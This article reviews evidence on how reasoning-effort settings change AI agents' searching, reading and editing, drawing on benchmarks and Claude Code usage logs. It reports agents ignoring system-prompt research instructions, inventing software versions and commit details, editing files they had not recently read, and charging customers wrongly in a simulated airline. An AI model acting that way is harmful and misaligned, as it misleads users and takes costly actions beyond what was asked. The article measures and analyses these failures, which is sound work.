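More searching can also achieve very little. The researchers translated most of the supporting documents into other languages but kept the questions in English. At high effort, the agent then ran 28.7 searches per question and answered 15.2% correctly. It had answered the same share correctly at low effort on the original documents, with about two searches per question.

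These results cover one small model from 2025, with a single run per question at each level, and they count searches, not distinct pages. But the direction matches what Sun and colleagues saw in coding, where GPT-5.6 Sol tried to look up answers online far more often at xhigh than at low effort.

### Running out of calls

If the harness limits the number of tool calls, an agent that searches more may never reach an answer. *EvoBrowseComp* allowed 40 calls per question. It tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning off, at high effort and at max effort, and averaged three runs.

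| Setting | Correct, English | Over the limit, English | Correct, Chinese | Over the limit, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 27.2% | 51.8% | 20.0% | 47.5% |
| High | 34.5% | 38.8% | 24.8% | 54.5% |
| Max | 16.5% | 75.5% | 10.8% | 82.5% |

Max effort had the worst scores, probably mostly because of runs that went over the limit rather than worse research. If every such run counted as wrong, the model at max effort was right on about 67% of the English questions it finished within the limit, compared with about 56% at each of the other settings. The questions it finished may have been easier, however.

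The number of calls didn't always rise with effort, either. With reasoning off, the model went over the limit more often than at high effort on the English questions, but slightly less often on the Chinese ones.

### Skipped searches and ignored instructions

FutureSearch, which sells AI research agents, noticed the opposite problem in Claude Opus 4.6. At low effort, the model seemed to ignore the system prompt's instructions to reason thoroughly and its guidance on when and how to search the web. Medium was the lowest effort level at which it followed these instructions. According to FutureSearch, the effort setting also governs how many tool calls the model makes and how thoroughly it cross-checks results.

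FutureSearch noticed this while reading trajectories from its own benchmark. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark with 89 tasks and a frozen set of web pages, so that changes to the live web would not affect the results. FutureSearch's later comparisons of effort levels use more than 150 tasks, but FutureSearch doesn't say how many trajectories showed the problem or how many searches the agent ran at each level.

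FutureSearch says that the settings on OpenAI's and Google's models, unlike Claude's, mainly limit how much the model thinks. The thirteenfold rise in searches on gpt-oss-20b contradicts this for at least one OpenAI model.

Anthropic warns that two newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, may also skip searches at low effort. At that level, Fable 5.1 is more likely than Fable 5 to answer from memory. Anthropic suggests raising effort for the affected turns or adding a prompt instruction to search for any name that the model doesn't confidently recognise or that belongs to a fast-moving field, such as AI. The instruction includes a warning that partial knowledge is what makes an outdated answer sound authoritative.

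Anthropic gives no rates for these skipped searches. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, the nearest independent check, GPT-5.5 often answered data questions without using a tool, even at high effort. A multi-agent setup that asked for evidence from outside the model reduced this behavior more than higher effort did.

Instructions can also make an agent search too much. Martin reports that telling Claude Opus 5 to "be maximally thorough" in a customer-support test led to dozens of unneeded searches of the company's knowledge base.

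### Whether the extra work improves the answers

FutureSearch's *Anthropic is the only frontier lab where more reasoning helps performance* compares scores and costs on its benchmark.

| Model | Score, low effort | Score, high effort | Cost per task, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1% | 55.0% | $0.24 to $0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.4% | 54.9% | $0.27 to $0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.9% | 54.8% | $0.31 to $0.46 |
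| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 48.1% | $0.25 to $0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.9% | 47.9% | $0.05 to $0.14 |

In FutureSearch's *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy*, every model cost more at high effort, but only two scored higher. FutureSearch suggests that models at high effort second-guess good findings and pursue marginal sources. That would mean they read more widely with little benefit, but FutureSearch publishes no page counts to confirm this. Apart from Sonnet 4.6's gain, the scores differ by two points or less, which could easily be chance with about 150 tasks.

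Opus 4.6 scored only 1.9 points lower at low effort, even though it seemed not to follow the research instructions there. Either the instructions did little to raise scores on these tasks, or the model followed them more often than FutureSearch's account suggests.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, studied older models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini. Their abstract states that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but their detailed results are less negative. Accuracy fell in 17 of 36 comparisons, stayed the same in 4 and rose in 15. The web tasks were almost evenly split:

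| Tasks | Accuracy fell | No change | Accuracy rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, 33 web errands | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| GAIA, 165 research questions | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Online Mind2Web, 300 tasks on live websites | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| All web tasks | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Coding, science and customer service | 12 | 3 | 9 |

On Online Mind2Web, the largest of the three web benchmarks, no score changed by more than two points. Most of the results come from single runs. The Claude models ran either with a budget of 4,096 reasoning tokens, labeled "high", or with no reasoning, so these comparisons provide little evidence about the effort levels on current models.

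Reasoning sometimes made runs cheaper. Running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GAIA cost $415 with reasoning off and $114 with it on, at similar accuracy (37.0% and 35.8%, respectively). The model may have replaced some trial and error with reasoning, but the cost alone doesn't show whether it ran fewer searches.

Cross-checking could be one of the better uses of extra effort. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents on AssistantBench succeeded in 77% of runs in which they checked a key result against a second source, and in 55% of runs in which they didn't. These figures exclude runs in which the agent declined to answer. Easy questions may also be easier to cross-check, so the checking may not explain the whole difference.

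The number of searches an agent makes is a poor predictor of whether it answers correctly. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark of questions about Korea, allowed ten searches per question. GPT-5.5 averaged 7.09 searches when it was right and 9.21 when it was wrong, probably because harder questions lead to more searches and more mistakes. Raising the limit to 20 searches lowered one model's accuracy by one point and raised another's by four.

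The benefit of effort may also depend on whether the agent is researching a question or navigating a website. *Ares* (2026) describes a system that chooses low, medium or high effort for each step. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, the system succeeded 46.5% of the time, compared with 45.0% at constant high effort. The researchers observed that too much reasoning could make the agent lose track of the task or format an action incorrectly. Deep-research tasks were much more sensitive to effort, and the system had to identify precisely which steps could use less reasoning. It came close to the high-effort success rate on these tasks with 41.8% fewer tokens.

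### Actions in a browser

A browser agent can also submit forms, send messages and buy things, and some of these actions can't be undone. The evidence on effort in browsing agents covers reading, and no published study appears to measure how often agents take these actions without permission at different effort levels.

*CLASHarness* reports step counts for agents that operate a computer. Claude Opus 5 averaged 7.99 steps per run at low effort, 9.65 at medium and 11.12 at high, while its success rate barely changed (23.5%, 25.3% and 25.2%). But an extra step may be a click that the task requires, so these counts can't show whether the agent went beyond the request.

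Kapoor and colleagues give examples of harmful actions in a simulated airline's customer service. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.1 charged a customer $2,010 against a budget of $1,000, using the wrong payment method. With reasoning off, it charged the wrong credit card and couldn't reverse the payment. These are hand-picked cases from a harness that the researchers later excluded because its prompt contained examples from the test. They show that such errors can happen in either mode, but they don't show whether reasoning makes them more or less common.

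The customers in these examples had asked for a booking or a change, and the agent got the details wrong. A test of overreach would need a request that doesn't include buying, such as finding the cheapest flight, and a record of how often the agent booked it anyway at each effort level.

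## Evidence from coding tools in everyday use

When a company changes a coding tool's default effort level, everyone who hasn't chosen a level switches to the new default at once, for both easy and hard tasks. This creates a natural experiment. Comparing behaviour before and after the change can show what the setting does if little else changed, even though nobody assigned users to groups. Claude Code's default changed twice in spring 2026, but several other things also changed during that period.

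### What Anthropic changed

According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 from high to medium on 4 March and restored it on 7 April. At high effort, Opus 4.6 had sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency" on most tasks.

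Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, gives the date as 3 March and calls medium the best balance of intelligence, delay and cost for most users. According to Fortune (2026), he also cited feedback that Claude used too many tokens per task. In Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), Anthropic denies that a shortage of computing power played a part.

After Claude Code's default effort changed to medium, users soon complained that it felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to see, but most users stayed on medium. After more complaints, Anthropic restored the old default and called the change "the wrong tradeoff". Its account doesn't show whether the agent read or edited differently at medium effort, because it gives no counts of tool calls, files read or lines changed.

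| Dates in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| From 9 February | Opus 4.6 decides for itself how long to think on each turn ("adaptive thinking") |
| 4 March to 7 April | The default effort level is medium instead of high |
| 5 to 12 March | Readable thinking gradually disappears from the logs on users' machines |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug keeps deleting earlier thinking in sessions that have been idle for over an hour |
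| 16 April | Opus 4.7 arrives with xhigh as its default |
| 16 to 20 April | An instruction in the system prompt limits the length of messages |

The last change, the brevity instruction, told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

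The comparison was controlled, so the other changes don't undermine it. If the evaluation scored the work rather than the messages, a limit that applied only to messages made the work slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or say how many evaluations it ran. If it ran many, a drop in one could be chance, though finding it in both models makes that less likely. It also doesn't say whether the agent read fewer files, planned less or wrote terser code.

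InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes a Reddit user who thinks wording such as "short and concise" makes the agent skip rereading its source material. The user found the wording still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had withdrawn the instruction, and wrote a script to counteract it. InfoQ says the reported improvement confirms Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script targeted five problems at once, and only some of them concerned brevity.

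Logs from mid-April would be especially hard to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026), users who had never set an effort level moved to xhigh automatically. Opus 4.7 calls tools less often than Opus 4.6 and starts fewer subagents. Someone who upgraded on 16 April therefore got a new model, a higher effort level and the brevity instruction on the same day. Fewer tool calls could come from the model or the instruction, and the higher effort level could hide either effect.

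### Reads per edit in one team's logs

The most detailed figures on what users experienced come from the session records that Claude Code stores on their machines. vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* describes a GitHub issue that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, filed on 2 April. Her collaborator Ben Vanik published the full analysis, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), which Claude Opus 4.6 produced from his logs. It covers 234,760 tool calls in 6,852 session files from four systems-programming projects between 30 January and 1 April.

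| | 30 Jan to 12 Feb | 13 Feb to 7 Mar | 8 to 23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Reads as a share of tool calls | 46.5% | 37.7% | 31.0% |
| Edits as a share of tool calls | 7.1% | 13.2% | 15.4% |
| Edits to files not recently read | 72 | 3,476 | 5,028 |
| The same, as a share of edits | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Implied total edits | about 1,200 | about 14,400 | about 14,900 |

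Reads per edit is the number of read actions divided by the number of edit actions, so it doesn't measure how broadly an agent explores. However, vibecodehq describes the first figure as 6.6 files read for every file edited.

The agent's total reading roughly quadrupled even though reads per edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0, because edits grew almost thirteenfold (last row, calculated from the two rows above it). Multiplying edits by reads per edit gives about 7,700 reads in the first period and 29,800 in the third.

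For every 1,000 tool calls, reads fell from 465 to 310 and edits rose from 71 to 154. If edits had stayed at 71, the ratio of reads to edits would have fallen only to about 4.4, so most of the drop comes from more frequent editing. The agent may have been making careless changes and then correcting them, as Vanik believes, but a project that moves from investigation to writing code would produce a similar pattern.

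The edits to unread files may be more worrying. Vanik defines them as edits to files the agent hadn't read in its "recent tool history", but doesn't say how long that history is. Claude Code can reject an edit to a file the agent hasn't read at all, and Rhizome Lab's *Claude Code Session Log Analysis* records nine such rejections. Many of the 5,028 edits were therefore probably to files the agent had opened earlier in the session. If an agent read a file once and then edited it ten times, any edits made after the read dropped out of the recent history would count towards the total.

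An old read can still be a problem if the agent no longer has an accurate view of the file. In Vanik's logs, the agent sometimes inserted new code between a function and the comment explaining it. The share of file changes made by writing a whole file also rose from 4.9% to 10.0%. Vanik attributes this to the agent rewriting files instead of making targeted edits. However, the same tool creates new files, and the team was starting work on more projects at the time, so new files may account for some of the increase.

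### Did the lower default cause the drop?

Reads per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default, so most of the drop came too early for that change to explain it. The logs also end two weeks before the brevity instruction appeared and only six days after the bug did. These dates don't support InfoQ's view that the symptoms in the logs closely match the three causes Anthropic identified.

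Adaptive thinking fits the timing better. Each thinking block in the logs has a signature whose length closely tracks the length of the thinking, which made it possible to estimate the amount even after the text disappeared. The estimated median fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 later that month. It was about 560 in the first five days of March and about 600 from 12 March, so the new default doesn't seem to have reduced this team's typical thinking any further.

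The team may not have been using the default effort level, in which case a new default would not have affected them. According to *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), Laurenzo told Cherny that her team had been running at max effort for some time and it hadn't helped. vibecodehq quotes her as saying that no combination of effort settings had changed the agent's preference for the easiest fix.

There was a smaller drop around the time the default changed, from an average of about 3.0 reads per edit over the last two full weeks of February to about 2.0 over the two weeks from 9 March. But Vanik had just gone from running one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a codebase to running five to ten or more across ten projects. Doing different work and paying less attention to each session could have lowered the ratio even if the model had not changed.

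The starting point is also uncertain. Claude had deleted most of Vanik's January logs, so the first period covers only two weeks, part of which may predate the launch of Opus 4.6. In the few days of January logs that remain, the agent made 21.8 reads per edit, more than three times the figure for the following week. This variation came before any of the complaints, so the first period is a weak baseline.

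Some of the totals are also inconsistent. The table implies about 16,000 tool calls in the first period, but Vanik counts only 1,498 model requests in all of February and 97 in the surviving January logs. That would be about ten tool calls per request, compared with about two across the whole sample, so the request count is probably missing some early records.

Vanik also wrote a script that forces the agent to continue when its message contains phrases such as "should I continue?" It fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March. Forty of these cases were requests for permission, which would fit Hallie's claim that Claude checks in sooner at lower effort. Vanik reports no cases before 8 March, but he built the script in response to the behaviour, so it may not have been running before then. The categories he lists add up to 149, not 173.

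### Less reading without less editing

If lower effort reduced reading but not editing, the agent would change code it understood less well. Vanik's logs fit this pattern, but nothing in them links it to the effort setting.

The controlled runs by Badertdinov and Golubev give a better estimate of the effect's size. Their counts for Opus 4.8 imply 3.3 exploration and read actions per file-changing event at xhigh and 2.7 at low, so lower effort reduced reading somewhat more than editing. Vanik's closest equivalent, which counts searches as well as reads, fell from 8.7 to 2.8. A change of one effort level is unlikely to explain a drop that large, although Opus 4.6 may respond to effort differently from Opus 4.8.

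An agent that reads less per edit may still have read what it needs. To show that it changed code it didn't understand, a researcher would have to check whether it had seen the function it edited and the places that call it, then whether the edit broke anything. Neither the logs nor the controlled counts include these checks.

### What logs capture that benchmarks miss

The idle-session bug shows why usage logs are still worth having. It appeared only after a user had left a session idle for more than an hour, and most benchmarks run an agent from start to finish without a break. Anthropic says the bug got past code reviews and automated tests, and finding the cause took over a week. Because the agent kept working without a record of why it had chosen its approach, users saw repetition and odd tool choices. Someone looking only at tool calls could easily have blamed these on lower effort.

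In a separate case, Cherny examined five transcripts from a user who had complained about fabricated details. Every request had used high effort, but the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented a software version, part of a commit identifier and a list of packages. It was correct on the turns where it reasoned deeply. Cherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off. One user reported a huge improvement after doing so, but the user who supplied the transcripts saw similarly poor results afterwards.

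A session's effort level therefore doesn't reliably show how much the model thought before a given edit. The average amount of thinking across many high-effort runs could be high even if the model didn't think on a few turns, and it could have made the damaging change on one of those turns.

Benchmarks also leave out users' reactions. Vanik interrupted the agent 0.9 times per 1,000 tool calls in the first period and 5.9 times in the third. This may reflect worse work, or less patience after a bad week, but either way it is extra work for the user that a pass rate doesn't measure. *The Claude Code Nerf* points out that an independent daily benchmark of Claude Code still looked normal when Laurenzo filed her issue, and concludes that benchmarks miss small failures in long sessions. The problem could also have been specific to this team's kind of work, and the benchmark result is consistent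 with either explanation.

### Hard tasks and high effort

Larger usage datasets would make the evidence less dependent on one team, but the public figures don't settle how effort settings affect what agents do. Anthropic reports that each user prompt in Claude Code led to about 10 actions on average between October and April, and sometimes more than 100. This average combines sessions from before, during and after the period when medium effort was the default.

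The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that agents in Cursor process about ten input tokens for every token they write. This ratio doesn't measure reads per edit, because earlier history counts as input each time it is resent, so the ratio can rise during a longer run even if the agent opens no more files. Cursor, GitHub and OpenAI don't appear to have published figures that compare tool calls, accepted changes or reverted changes by effort level.

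Comparing how many files an agent opens at low and high effort in everyday use could easily mislead, because users tend to choose high effort for hard tasks. Suppose an agent always opens 5 files on an easy task and 25 on a hard one, regardless of the effort setting. If 90% of low-effort tasks are easy and 90% of high-effort tasks are hard, the agent opens an average of 7 files at low effort and 23 at high effort. High effort would appear to more than triple the agent's reading.

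The same bias can make high effort look harmful. Hard tasks fail more often and need larger changes, so developers might revert more high-effort edits even if the setting improved every one. Users may also raise the effort level after a failed attempt, so the high-effort run starts with bad edits already in the files. One Hacker News user, who lost about a day's work before noticing the new default, wrote that he now always uses max. If people with demanding work switch away from the default while others keep it, the two groups become even less comparable.

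Changing the default partly avoids this problem because it changes the effort level for users who didn't choose a new one. The best comparison would follow users who never touched the setting, from late February to 25 March, before the idle-session bug appeared. Users who had already fixed their own effort level would serve as a control group, since any other change to Claude Code should have affected them too. If reads per edit fell only in the first group, the new default would be the likely cause. Anthropic probably has the data for this comparison, because its telemetry records the effort level of each request.
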